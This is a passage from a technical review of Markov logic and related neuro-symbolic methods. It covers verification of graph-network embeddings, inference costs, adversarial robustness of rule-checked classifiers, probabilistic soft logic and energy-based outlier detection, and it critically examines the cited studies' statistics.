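Swapping D and τ, as in the second row, corrects the inequality. But the formula's value is still never positive, so the model never favours "same class" over "different class", for which the product is 0. The robot rules avoid this problem because doors and walls each have their own length penalty, and the model favours the label with the smaller penalty. For the class rule, only the formula in the third row makes nearby objects likely to share a class. This is the printed formula without its leading minus sign, so a negative learned weight would have the same effect, and the misprint need not have affected the results.

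### Learning from the reference network

Shakya and colleagues use two rules for graph neural networks, which compute an object's embedding from its own features and those of linked objects. The first is that neighbours have the same class, and the second is the distance rule with τ = 0.5.

Using one weight for all of a rule's groundings would be crude because some regions of an embedding are much denser than others. The program divides the groundings into blocks by repeatedly separating those with above-average values from those with below-average ones, until there are 200 blocks. It then learns a separate weight for each rule in each block.

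As in ordinary weight learning, the weights are chosen to make the known labels probable. Because the reference network's distances may be noisy, the objective sums over all possible distances instead of using only the observed ones. The gradient for each rule's weight is the rule's average value with the labels fixed as in the data, minus its average value with the labels left free. Shakya and colleagues replace each average with the rule's value in the single most probable world, as Singla and Domingos did.

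But their account of the two searches doesn't match that gradient. One search chooses both labels and distances, and the other chooses only the labels, with the distances fixed at the reference network's values. Neither search fixes the labels to be predicted at their known values, so on this account the program would never learn from those labels. The stated objective does use the known labels, but it leaves out the reference network's distances because it sums over the distances.

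Each search is a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The translation works as follows:

1. Every unknown yes-or-no fact becomes a variable that is 0 or 1.
2. The logical part of each grounding gets its own 0-or-1 variable z, which linear constraints force to match its truth value. For "p if and only if q", these are z ≥ p + q − 1, z ≥ 1 − p − q, z ≤ 1 − p + q and z ≤ 1 + p − q.
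3. Each grounding adds w·g·z to the objective, where g is the value of its numeric part. If the distance is known, g is a constant. If not, the program approximates its curve by straight segments.
4. A commercial solver, Gurobi, looks for the assignment with the largest total, which is the most probable world.

### From the best worlds to a comparison

To examine one grounding of a property, the program runs this search twice, once requiring the property's logical part to be true and once requiring it to be false. Call the two best totals M₊ and M₋. If N₊ worlds make it true and N₋ make it false, then

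M₊ − M₋ − ln N₋ ≤ ln(odds that it is true) ≤ M₊ − M₋ + ln N₊

because the sum over a group of worlds is at least its largest term and at most that term times the number of worlds. These bounds can be very loose. With a million worlds on each side, the true odds could be a million times higher or lower than exp(M₊ − M₋).

The method only compares bounds between two networks, though, and the terms with N are the same for both. Shakya and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that the difference in upper bounds is proportional to |(M₊\* − M₋\*) − (M̂₊ − M̂₋)| and the difference in lower bounds to |M̂₋ − M₋\*|, where an asterisk marks the reference network and a hat marks the tested one.

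The upper-bound measure is more meaningful than the lower-bound measure because it compares estimates of the log-odds. The lower-bound measure can change even when no probability does. For example, if two objects with known labels lie further apart in the tested network, the total of every world changes by the same amount, so M̂₋ shifts but all probabilities stay the same. Even equal upper bounds do not guarantee equal probabilities, because the bounds use only the best world on each side.

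### What does a pass mean?

The program samples one grounding from each block and calculates its bounds under both networks. Welch's t-test then compares the two networks' averages by dividing their difference by the standard error of that difference. The test doesn't assume that the values are equally spread out in both networks. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a failure. With around 200 groundings per network, this corresponds to a t-value above about 1.97 or below about −1.97.

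A pass therefore means only that the test found no significant difference in the sampled groundings, which is more likely when there are fewer of them. Suppose the tested network lowers every bound by 1, and the bounds vary between groundings with a standard deviation of 10. With 200 groundings, t is 1 and the network passes, but with 800, t is 2 and the same network fails. A paired test, which looks at the change in each grounding, would detect the shift with either sample size.

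The test can also miss differences that cancel out. Shakya and colleagues say they average the absolute gap for each grounding, but many of their t-values are negative, so the test must compare the plain averages. A network that makes half the bounds too high and the other half equally too low would pass.

Their definition of verification is stricter than the t-test because it requires both differences to be smaller than chosen tolerances, δ₁ and δ₂, which the t-test doesn't use. An equivalence test would fit the definition better because it would pass a network only if the data were precise enough to rule out a difference larger than the tolerance. A small sample would therefore make passing harder.

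Formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee because it proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. Some formal methods also use mixed integer programs, but their solver searches for an input that violates the property, and the property is proved if the solver shows that no such input exists. Shakya and colleagues can instead test looser relational properties, such as whether nearby objects share a class, but "compare" would describe their method better than "verify".

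### Graph networks with and without noise

The main experiment used three designs: graph convolutional networks (GCN), graph attention networks (GAT) and GraphSAGE, which samples an object's neighbours instead of using them all. Each design served in turn as the reference for the other two on three standard benchmarks, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Shakya and colleagues then repeated the tests on graphs with added noise, chosen so that classification accuracy stayed about the same. Counting t-values beyond ±1.97 as failures gives these totals, with six tests (two bounds on three benchmarks) in each cell:

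| Reference | Tested network | Failures, clean graphs | Failures, noisy graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | GraphSAGE | 0 | 3 |
| GCN | GAT | 0 | 1 |
| GraphSAGE | GCN | 2 | 0 |
| GraphSAGE | GAT | 2 | 3 |
| GAT | GCN | 1 | 2 |
| GAT | GraphSAGE | 1 | 1 |
| All | | 6 of 36 | 10 of 36 |

Shakya and colleagues conclude that embeddings from the clean graphs encode meaning, and that noise alters this meaning in several cases even though accuracy hardly changes. The second conclusion has weak support. A network has to pass on both bounds, and almost as many comparisons fail on clean graphs (6 of 18) as on noisy ones (7 of 18). With GraphSAGE as the reference, GCN does better with noise than without it.

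The effect of noise is hard to isolate in this experiment because the reference and the tested network always have different architectures. Comparing a GCN trained on the clean graph with one trained on the noisy graph would have been more direct. The results also depend on which network is the reference. On clean graphs, GraphSAGE passes every test when GCN is the reference, but GCN fails two of six when GraphSAGE is.

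### Students and tutoring systems

In knowledge tracing, a network predicts from a student's past answers whether the next one will be right, and its embeddings represent what the student knows. Shakya and colleagues used a recurrent network trained on simulated students as their reference. They trained three other versions on the same problems, reordered: one on several different orders, one with problems on the same concept swapped so that easier ones came first, and one with harder ones first.

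| Simulated data | Several orders | Easier first | Harder first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 problems, 1,000 students, 2 concepts | −0.29, −0.12 | 1.40, 1.44 | 0.92, 0.86 |
| 100 problems, 4,000 students, 5 concepts | 0.99, 1.88 | 1.95, 1.67 | 2.38, 1.70 |
| 50 problems, 4,000 students, 5 concepts | 0.56, 1.12 | 0.98, 1.16 | 2.13, 3.51 |

Each cell gives the t-values for the upper and lower bounds. Only the version with harder problems first fails, and it fails on two of the three data sets. This fits the idea that putting hard problems before their prerequisites changes what the network learns. The experiment is the most persuasive of them because there was a reason to expect that version to differ. But on the data with 100 problems, "easier first" passes at 1.95 and "harder first" fails at 2.38, a gap too small to show that the two orders have different effects.

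The last experiment used records from MATHia, a commercial program for teaching mathematics in schools. The reference network predicted whether a student would get each step of a problem right, and the tested network predicted what level of hint the student would need. To compare them, Shakya and colleagues defined success as more than 75% of steps correct for the reference network, and as fewer than 25% of hints at the two most detailed levels for the tested network.

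As the researchers trained the hint network on more topics, its upper bounds moved closer to the reference network's across 50 queries. They infer that a tutoring system could give better hints to students who had worked on more topics. They support this with a plot of the bounds, without t-values, and did not measure the quality of the hints or how much students learned.

### Later work from the same group

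Shakya's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Neuro-Symbolic AI Techniques to Advance Model Verification, Scalability and Equity*, extends the framework to a mixture of hybrid networks, each with its own weights.

Thapa Magar, Shakya and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Relational Explanations*, use weighted rules to check GNNExplainer, a program that picks out the graph links that led to a network's prediction. They run GNNExplainer on simplified versions of the graph and learn a weight for each link from the results. Their rules take the form "x and y and the prediction" instead of "x and y imply the prediction", because implications, which are true whenever x or y is false, tended to make the distribution uniform.

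To evaluate the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring links, retrained the network and tested whether its predictions had changed. The test counts as a success only if the change is statistically significant, which is harder to show with a small sample. On most of the seven benchmarks, removing the links chosen by the new scores changed predictions more clearly than removing those GNNExplainer rated highest. On WebKB, where the network was only 50–60% accurate, the two methods did about equally well.

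Shah and colleagues apply hybrid rules to image captions, combining concepts from a caption with a numeric measure of how well each concept fits the image. They learn the rules' weights from the images and captions used to fine-tune the captioning models. BLIP2, the only one of the five models built around a large language model, ranked first on standard measures of caption quality, but its captions were less probable under the rules than those of the runner-up, XLAN. Shah and colleagues infer that BLIP2 relies more on knowledge from before fine-tuning.

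They also asked 1,000 crowd workers whether training examples chosen by the method explained each model's captions. They report that the ratings for BLIP2 differed significantly from those for all four other models, but by their own t-values only the differences from XLAN and M2 are significant. *On Explaining Visual Captioning with Hybrid Markov Logic Networks* (Shah, Sarkhel and Venugopal, 2025) develops this way of choosing examples further.

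A correct caption can have a low probability under these rules. In one image, BLIP2 correctly identified a hard-to-see refrigerator, apparently from its GE logo. The caption scored low because the fine-tuning examples gave little support for that inference.

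## What does the score cost to compute, and does it hold up under attack?

Markov logic involves four different computations, and only the first is reliably cheap:

| Computation | Example of its use | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of one known world | Ranking images by outlier score | One check per grounding |
| World with the lowest energy | Choosing the best action for a car | NP-hard |
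| Probability of a statement, given evidence | Deciding whether a text is unsafe | #P-complete |
| Partition function Z | Absolute probability of a world | As hard as the row above |

NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists, and #P problems involve counting the solutions. In both, a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. No known method solves the hardest problems in either class in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

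### Checking one world

The time needed to compute a known world's energy depends mainly on the number of groundings. A rule with k variables has n^k groundings over n objects, so the three-variable rule "friends of friends are friends" has a million groundings for 100 people. The count is manageable for short rules, but each additional variable multiplies it by n.

Richardson and Domingos give a proof, due to Dan Suciu, that counting a clause's true groundings is #P-complete in the length of the clause. The proof uses a database with two objects, 0 and 1, in which R(0,0) is false and R(0,1), R(1,0) and R(1,1) are true, so R(a,b) means "a or b is 1". For example, the formula "(a or b) and (b or c)" becomes R(a,b) ∧ R(b,c), which holds for five of the eight choices of a, b and c. Its negation is the clause "not R(a,b), or not R(b,c)", which therefore has three true groundings. A fast way to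 count the true groundings of long clauses would also count the solutions of long formulas of this kind, a problem already known to be #P-complete.

### Searching for the best world

MaxWalkSAT is the usual program for finding the world with the lowest energy. It picks a broken clause at random, repairs it by changing the truth value of one fact in it, and repeats. Each repair may break other clauses, and the program is not guaranteed to find the lowest-energy world.

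Listing the groundings can take longer than the search. Niu and colleagues found that Alchemy, the standard Markov logic program at the time, spent over 96% of its running time on grounding in one benchmark. On a task of matching duplicate records, grounding took Alchemy more than seven hours. *Tuffy* did it with database queries in less than two minutes.

*Tuffy* also splits a problem into independent parts where it can, then searches each part separately and saves the best state it finds for each. A search over the whole problem can disturb parts that it has already solved. If 200 parts are each in their best state half the time, all of them are in their best state together only 2^−200 of the time. On an information-extraction task, Niu and colleagues calculate that searching the whole problem would take at least 2^200 more steps to reach an equally good world.

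### Estimating a probability

The probability of a statement given some evidence is a ratio of two sums over worlds, and these sums usually have too many terms to compute directly.

Richardson and Domingos first reduce the network to the part needed for the query. Their program starts from the facts in the query, adds every fact that shares a grounding with them, and continues outwards until it reaches facts whose values are known. It then runs Gibbs sampling on this smaller network, starting from high-probability worlds found by MaxWalkSAT. The estimated probability is the share of sampled worlds in which the statement is true.

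Strong rules make this sampling unreliable, as they do in neural Markov logic networks. Suppose the only rule is "A is true exactly when B is true", with weight 10. The worlds where both are true and where both are false are equally probable, but the sampler must break the rule to move between them, which it does only about once in 22,000 updates. A shorter run may report that A is almost certainly true or almost certainly false, when its probability is one half. Jung and colleagues note that exact inference is generally intractable for neural Markov logic networks too, because ordinary Markov logic networks are a special case of them.

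### Counting worlds in groups

The shortcut for interchangeable objects is to add up whole groups of worlds at once. Take the rule that friends have similar smoking habits, with weight w, and suppose k of n people smoke. An ordered pair of people with the same habit satisfies the rule whether or not they are friends, so it contributes a factor of 1 + 1 = 2. A pair with different habits contributes 1 + e^−w. In terms of energy, the partition function is

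Z = Σₖ (n choose k) · 2^(k² + (n−k)²) · (1 + e^−w)^(2k(n−k))

For ten people, this sum has 11 terms, while listing every world would take 2^110.

*Faster Lifting for Ordered Domains with Predecessor Relations* (2025) calls a counting method "domain-lifted" if its running time, for fixed rules, is polynomial in the number of objects. The paper speeds up counting when the objects form a sequence and rules can refer to the previous object. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* finds that, for rules with two variables, counting takes polynomial time with one ordering of the objects but is intractable in general with two.

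Evidence about particular pairs also makes counting harder, because once Anna and Bob are known to be friends, they are no longer interchangeable with everyone else. *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence* (2025) shows that counting remains tractable if the known links form a graph that is close enough to a tree.

These advances help with populations and networks, but not with a detector that examines one image at a time, because a single object has no others to be interchangeable with.

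### Why the image detector is cheap

A detector for single images avoids most of these difficulties because each rule has one grounding, the concept classifiers determine every truth value, and ranking images by energy does not require computing Z.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier translate their rules into operations that a graphics processor applies to many images in parallel. On an Nvidia A100, checking 43 traffic-sign rules added several milliseconds per batch. For batches of more than 128 images, the neural networks accounted for most of the running time. Leaving out Z reduced the overhead. But Z depends on the weights and not on the image, so a program that needed it could compute its 1,720 terms once after training and store the result.

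Running separate networks for class, colour and shape is the larger computational load. A shared network would need less computation, but in the traffic-sign tests its correlated errors made the rules almost useless.

Adding concepts would make training harder before it slowed scoring. If rules linked all 40 labels in the CelebA face data, Z would have 2^40 terms (about 1.1 trillion). The energy of one face would still be a short sum, but learning the weights would require pseudo-likelihood or another shortcut.

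### Splitting a sum into clusters

R²-Guard, the text filter, has to sum over all 2^n worlds of its n predicates. Kang and Li reduce the work with a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities in stages:

1. Draw a graph in which each rule between two categories is a link.
2. Divide the categories into clusters with few links between them.
3. Add the predicate "unsafe" to every cluster.
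4. Sum over the worlds of the first cluster to update the probability of "unsafe", then move on to the next cluster.

With 20 categories, the full sum covers 2^21 worlds, or about 2.1 million. Splitting them into four clusters of five reduces this to 4 × 2^6 = 256 worlds.

The result is exact if no rule links categories in different clusters and each cluster starts from the probability that the previous one produced. The clusters are then independent once the value of "unsafe" is fixed, so each one multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by its own factor. Rules that link categories in different clusters make the result approximate, because the circuit ignores them.

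In Kang and Li's tests, the area under the precision–recall curve changed negligibly, by at most 0.006 in either direction on any of the six data sets. Reasoning time fell from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text, but total time fell only from 1.45 to 1.35 seconds because the category classifiers account for most of it.

### Rules as votes against an attack

An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Gürel and colleagues designed their 2021 road-sign system, KEMLP, to resist this by checking a main classifier against auxiliary classifiers for a sign's shape and content. The rules run in two directions:

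- A "permissive" rule goes from the auxiliary output to the answer, as in "if the shape is an octagon, this is a stop sign".
- A "preventative" rule goes from the answer to the auxiliary output, as in "if this is a stop sign, the shape is an octagon".

The result is a weighted vote. The main classifier adds its weight to the log-odds of "stop sign" if it predicts "stop sign" and subtracts it otherwise. A permissive rule adds its weight when its auxiliary classifier outputs "yes", and a preventative rule subtracts its weight when the output is "no". In all other cases, the rules have no effect. Suppose stickers on a stop sign cause the main classifier, which has weight 2, to misclassify it, but the octagon detector still works and its permissive rule has weight 3. The log-odds of "stop sign" are −2 + 3 = 1, a probability of 73%.

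Gürel and colleagues prove a condition under which the whole system is more accurate than the main classifier. Let there be n auxiliary classifiers of each kind. Each has a truth rate α, the chance that it votes when it should, and a false rate ε, the chance that it votes when it should not. The condition is

(a′ − ½ + Σα − Σε)/(n + 1) > √(4 ln(1/(1 − a))/(n + 1))

Here a is the main classifier's average accuracy over clean and attacked images, and a′ is its accuracy on either group alone. The inequality must hold for both groups. It must also hold for true stop signs, where α comes from the permissive classifiers and ε from the preventative ones, and for other signs, where those roles are swapped.

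For example, suppose half of all images are attacked, and the main classifier is right on 99% of clean images and 5% of attacked ones. If every auxiliary classifier has a truth rate of 80% and a false rate of 10%, the condition holds with eight of each kind. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The proof assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent given the true label and whether the image is attacked. Under that assumption, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of classifiers grows. The guarantee does not hold if the classifiers all fail on the same images.

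The results from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest:

| Test | Main classifier alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 8 of 255 levels | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 32 of 255 levels | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Physical attacks on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% |

The result in the last row probably comes from about 40 images, because every accuracy in that experiment is a multiple of 2.5%. A main classifier trained specifically against physical attacks reached 90% accuracy without rules and 100% with them.

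Gürel and colleagues gave the attacker a model's internal parameters only in attacks on the main classifier. They also tested attacks developed on an imitation of the whole system, but not attacks with full knowledge of every classifier and rule. The results therefore show that the auxiliary classifiers can correct a main classifier under attack, but they are weaker evidence of how the system holds up when an attacker targets all the classifiers.

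To avoid breaking a rule, an attacker would have to make several classifiers wrong in a consistent way. For example, to pass off a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the attacker would also have to make the shape and content outputs match a speed-limit sign. Causing a false alarm in an outlier detector is easier, because one wrong label can be enough to break a rule.

### From bounds on classifiers to a bound on the answer

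Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Certified robustness requires a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the answer. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give such proofs for classifiers whose outputs feed into a Markov logic network.

They start with each classifier separately, using randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over copies of the image with random noise added. Let p be the averaged output, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and C the largest change allowed, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. After any such change, the output lies between

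Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.9 and C equals σ, the output cannot fall below 0.61.

The next step is to find the lowest and highest probability that the network can give for its conclusion when each classifier's output may lie anywhere in its range. Suppose the classifiers for "stop sign" and "octagon" both report 0.9, and the only rule is "if x is an octagon, then x is a stop sign", with weight 3:

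| Largest change | Classifiers under attack | Lowest stop-sign output | Lowest probability after applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | both | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 2σ | stop sign only | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| 2σ | both | 0.24 | 0.29 |

In the second row, the rule keeps the answer above 0.5 even though the main output could fall to 0.24. In the third row, the octagon output could fall too, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to stay above 0.5.

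With one rule, the worst case is easy to find. In a larger network, raising a classifier's output can either raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, so an exact answer may require checking every combination of lowest and highest outputs. With 25 classifiers there are 33.5 million combinations, and each requires its own sums over possible worlds.

Yang and colleagues prove that no general shortcut can make exact certification easier than inference. Suppose the conclusion is true in worlds with total unnormalised probability Z₁ and false in worlds with total Z₀. Adding a rule that states the conclusion, with weight β, gives it the probability

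e^β Z₁/(Z₀ + e^β Z₁)

This probability is most sensitive to small changes in β when it equals one half, which happens at β = ln(Z₀/Z₁). Anyone with a program that certifies robustness exactly could find this β by trial and error and calculate the ratio of the two sums from it. Certification is therefore at least as hard as estimating that ratio, which is #P-hard in general.

The log-probability of the conclusion is the logarithm of one sum minus the logarithm of another. When a program can compute both sums exactly, the practical method bounds the two logarithms separately, as if the attacker could choose a different change for each. The resulting bound may overestimate the danger but never underestimates it. Adding terms to both logarithms reduces the overestimate, and the bound remains valid even if the search for the best terms is poor.

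On images of 18 kinds of primate, Yang and colleagues used 25 classifiers, one for each kind and seven for groups such as apes and monkeys. The rules stated which kinds belong to which group and which groups exclude each other. At one noise level (σ = 0.25), the share of images with a certified correct answer was:

| Largest change | Share of classifiers attacked | One classifier, no rules | Classifiers with rules |
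|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 53.1% | 85.0% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 52.4% | 60.3% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 20.2% | 76.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 20.0% | 34.2% |

The rows with few attacked classifiers overstate how much the rules help, because in a real system all the classifiers would usually see the same altered image, and an attacker could affect them all. The rules also don't help when the true and false labels belong to the same group. They make it harder to pass off a gorilla as a siamang, which is in a different group of apes, but not as a chimpanzee, which is in the same group.

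### Certifying the whole system at once

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids both the sums over worlds and the separate bounds by training a graph neural network to approximate the Markov logic network's conclusions. The graph network's nodes are classifier outputs and its links come from the rules, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. Training alternates between fitting the graph network to the rules and adjusting the rules' weights.

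They then apply randomized smoothing to the complete system, from image to final answer. The system processes many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. The approximation does not weaken this guarantee, because the guarantee concerns the system that actually runs. It also does not promise that the answer is correct, or that it matches what exact inference would have given.

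| Data | Size of change covered | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with listed attributes | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Images of words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| German traffic signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 altered features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The percentages are shares of test cases with a certified correct answer. The rules helped least on traffic signs, where the earlier method was already strong. The changes covered there are also small, far smaller than repainting a sign. In a 32 × 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.4 spread evenly shifts each value by less than two brightness levels out of 255.

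Kirchheim and Ortmeier's rule score could have a simpler robustness certificate because it depends only on the concept labels. If smoothing guarantees that each label stays the same for input changes up to some size, the energy also stays the same for changes up to the smallest of those sizes. This guarantee doesn't require a sum over worlds, and it would hold even if the score were wrong.

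## How does it differ from strict logic, graded truth and a classifier's own energy?

Suppose three networks examine the same sign. The class network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.7, the colour network gives "red" 0.9, and the shape network gives "octagon" 0.2 and "circle" 0.8. The rules are the ones invented for the earlier traffic-sign example: a stop sign is red (weight 3), a stop sign is an octagon (weight 4), and an octagon is a stop sign (weight 2). Whether this sign looks suspicious, and by how much, depends on the scoring method.

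### Accept or reject

Strict logic, as in LogicOOD, keeps only the most probable label from each network. Here the labels are stop sign, red and circle, which break the shape rule, so the system rejects the image. Strict logic needs no weights, but it does need rules without exceptions and networks that rarely make mistakes. It can show which rule was broken, but it cannot rank rejected images by how strange they are.

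Jin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicAD*, apply strict logic to factory inspection, where the fault may be a missing or misplaced item instead of visible damage. Their system checks a written description of the image:

1. A vision-language model such as GPT-4o describes the image three times, guided by prompts about positions and numbers. A filter discards descriptions that differ too much from the others.
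2. A language model translates a remaining description into logical statements, such as "there is one apple on the left".
3. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, checks whether the statements contradict the rules for a normal image.

In one example, a normal breakfast box has either an apple or a nectarine on the left, but not both. If the description mentions both, the program reports the smallest set of statements that contradicts the rules, here "one apple on the left" and "one nectarine on the left". Markov logic would instead report the broken rule and its weight. Extra rules deal with gaps in the description, for instance by counting an expected item as absent if the description leaves it out.

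The prover reached an F1 score of 83.3% on the logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO, a benchmark with five kinds of product. A separate score, based on the similarity between descriptions of the normal and tested images, reached an F1 score of 83.7% at its best threshold and an AUROC of 86.0%. The prover gives a yes-or-no answer and needs no threshold, but that also leaves an operator with nothing to adjust when there are too many false alarms.

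A valid proof can still reach a wrong conclusion if it starts from a wrong description. GPT-4o counted less accurately as the number of identical objects grew, and miscounting by one tangerine is enough to contradict the rules. Better description models should therefore help, and replacing LLaVA 1.5 with LLaVA 1.6 raised the F1 score from 71.0% to 78.1%.

### From a full charge to a partial one

Kirchheim and Ortmeier's detector adds weights to the rules and gives the same three labels an energy of 4 whether "octagon" has a probability of 0.49 or 0.01. Treating the probabilities as soft evidence, as R2-Guard does, accounts for that difference but requires summing over possible worlds.

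Probabilistic soft logic (PSL) lets a statement be partly true. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, describe how it works. Every grounded predicate has a truth value between 0 and 1, and the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic combine these values:

- a and b: max(a + b − 1, 0)
- a or b: min(a + b, 1)
- not a: 1 − a

These formulas agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1. "If a then b" means "not a, or b", so its truth value is min(1 − a + b, 1). The rule is fully true when b is at least as true as a. Otherwise its truth value is a − b below 1, so its distance to satisfaction is max(a − b, 0).

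In the example, "if stop sign, then octagon" has a distance of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The other two rules have a distance of 0. PSL multiplies each distance by the rule's weight and adds up the results, so the energy is 4 × 0.5 = 2. In general, for truth values y,

E(y) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(ℓⱼ(y), 0)^pⱼ

where each ℓⱼ is a linear function and pⱼ is 1 or 2. This is a hinge-loss energy. Each penalty is flat at zero while the rule holds and rises once it fails. As in Markov logic, the probability is proportional to e^−E, but it is now a density over continuous truth values.

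| Stop sign | Red | Octagon | Strict logic | Markov logic, top answers | PSL, linear | PSL, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | reject | 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.49 | reject | 4 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.51 | accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | reject | 4 | 3.92 | 3.84 |

Between the second and third rows, a change of 0.02 in one output lowers the Markov logic energy from 4 to 0, while the PSL energy hardly changes. The PSL score still breaks down by rule, and it also shows how badly each rule fails.

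If the truth values are probabilities, the distance is the lowest possible probability that the rule is violated. With a 0.7 chance of a stop sign and a 0.2 chance of an octagon, the chance of a stop sign that is not an octagon is at least 0.5. It would be 0.56 if the two were independent. PSL bases its penalty on the minimum, which is the most lenient reading of the outputs.

This leniency can hide outliers. Suppose the networks spread their probabilities evenly for an image, giving each of 43 classes 0.023 and each of five shapes 0.2. Every rule from a class to its shape then has a distance of 0, as it would for a perfect stop sign. Rules with several conditions also have less effect when the networks' outputs are uncertain. Four conditions with a truth value of 0.75 each have a joint truth value of 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0, so a rule that requires all four adds nothing to the energy.

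### Finding the best state

PSL can also treat the networks' outputs as first estimates instead of fixed truth values, and search for the truth values with the lowest energy. Suppose an extra penalty of weight 1 pulls each value towards its network's output. If all penalties are squared, the best state lowers "stop sign" from 0.70 to 0.48, raises "octagon" from 0.20 to 0.42 and leaves "red" at 0.90. If all penalties are linear, any state in which "stop sign" and "octagon" have the same value between 0.2 and 0.7 is equally good. Bach and colleagues recommend squared penalties for such conflicts because the result reflects the strength of the evidence on each side.

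The search is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. Each penalty is the larger of zero and a linear function, so its graph never bends downwards. Squaring these penalties and adding them with non-negative weights keeps the total convex. The permitted truth values form a cube, sometimes cut by linear constraints, and a straight line between any two permitted states stays within that region. If every value had to be 0 or 1, only the corners of the cube would remain, and finding the best one would be NP-hard.

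Bach and colleagues prove that, for linear penalties from clauses with non-negative weights, the PSL problem is the same as a known approximation to the true-or-false problem. With suitable rounding, its solution satisfies, on average, at least 75% of the weight that the best true-or-false state satisfies. This limits violations only weakly, because with 43 equally weighted rules that can all hold together, it would allow more than ten broken rules on average.

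Convexity also rules out negative weights, which would make the penalties concave. The face detector's rule that lipstick wearers have grey hair probably has a negative weight, so PSL could not use it directly. A modeller could replace it with three positively weighted clauses that give the same ranking when every predicate is true or false. But if "lipstick" and "grey hair" both have a truth value of 0.5, all three clauses are fully satisfied, and the model gives this undecided state a lower penalty than three of the four definite ones.

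### Soft rules for street scenes

*Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) used PSL to correct a small network that labels the pixels of a street scene. Its rules classified an object as a pedestrian, traffic sign or traffic signal based on its colours, the surface beneath it, the background and nearby objects. A hard constraint made the truth values of the three classes add up to 1.

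The learned weights separated useful rules from useless ones. "An object on a pedestrian walkway is a pedestrian" got a weight of 0.957, while "an object near a traffic sign is a pedestrian" got 0.00014. The rule that a white and blue object is a traffic sign is listed twice, with weights of 0.542 and 0.841, so its effective weight is 1.383.

Adilova and colleagues then distorted the images with extra brightness, fog, frost or snow. The network's scores dropped sharply as the distortion increased, while the scores from the rules changed little. Combining the two gave better results than the network alone.

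The program took the outlines of the objects from the correct answers, which a real car would not have, and the distortions did not affect those outlines. The test set had about 2,000 traffic signs but only 20 pedestrians. Some of the apparent robustness was also accidental, because brightness and snow added white to the images, which raised the confidence that the colour rules assigned to traffic signs.

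### The classifier's own energy

The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses no rules. It is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

where fᵢ(x) is the classifier's logit for class i. A high value suggests an unfamiliar image. The score needs only a trained classifier, without concept labels or rule weights.

The three probabilities in the example are not enough to calculate the classifier's energy, because adding the same number to every logit lowers the energy by that number but leaves the probabilities unchanged. If "stop sign" has a probability of 0.7, the energy is −10.36 when its logit is 10 and −2.36 when its logit is 2. Colour and shape affect the score only if they change the class logits, and you cannot tell from the score that the shape was the problem.

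A classifier's energy can be written as −log Z, where Z is the partition function of a Markov logic network. The network has a rule "the class is i" with weight fᵢ(x) for each class, and a hard rule that exactly one class is correct, so Z = Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)). This energy differs from the energy of a broken rule, though they share a name. The weights fᵢ(x) are the classifier's logits, which change with the image, unlike the weights in Kirchheim and Ortmeier's detector. Z therefore also changes with the image, and the score depends only on Z.

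In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one had almost the same top probability (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11). A classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 accepted an average of 51.0% of outliers when images were scored by top probability and 33.0% when they were scored by energy, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six outlier sets.

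Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar images. But the training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so it does not determine the overall level of the logits. Each classifier therefore has to be tested to see whether it gives unfamiliar images a higher energy. In Kirchheim and Ortmeier's experiments, the energy score had an AUROC of 99.1% on traffic signs but 45.2% on faces, which is worse than guessing. Adding weighted rules raised the AUROC on faces to 73.9%, but the rules alone reached 84.1%.

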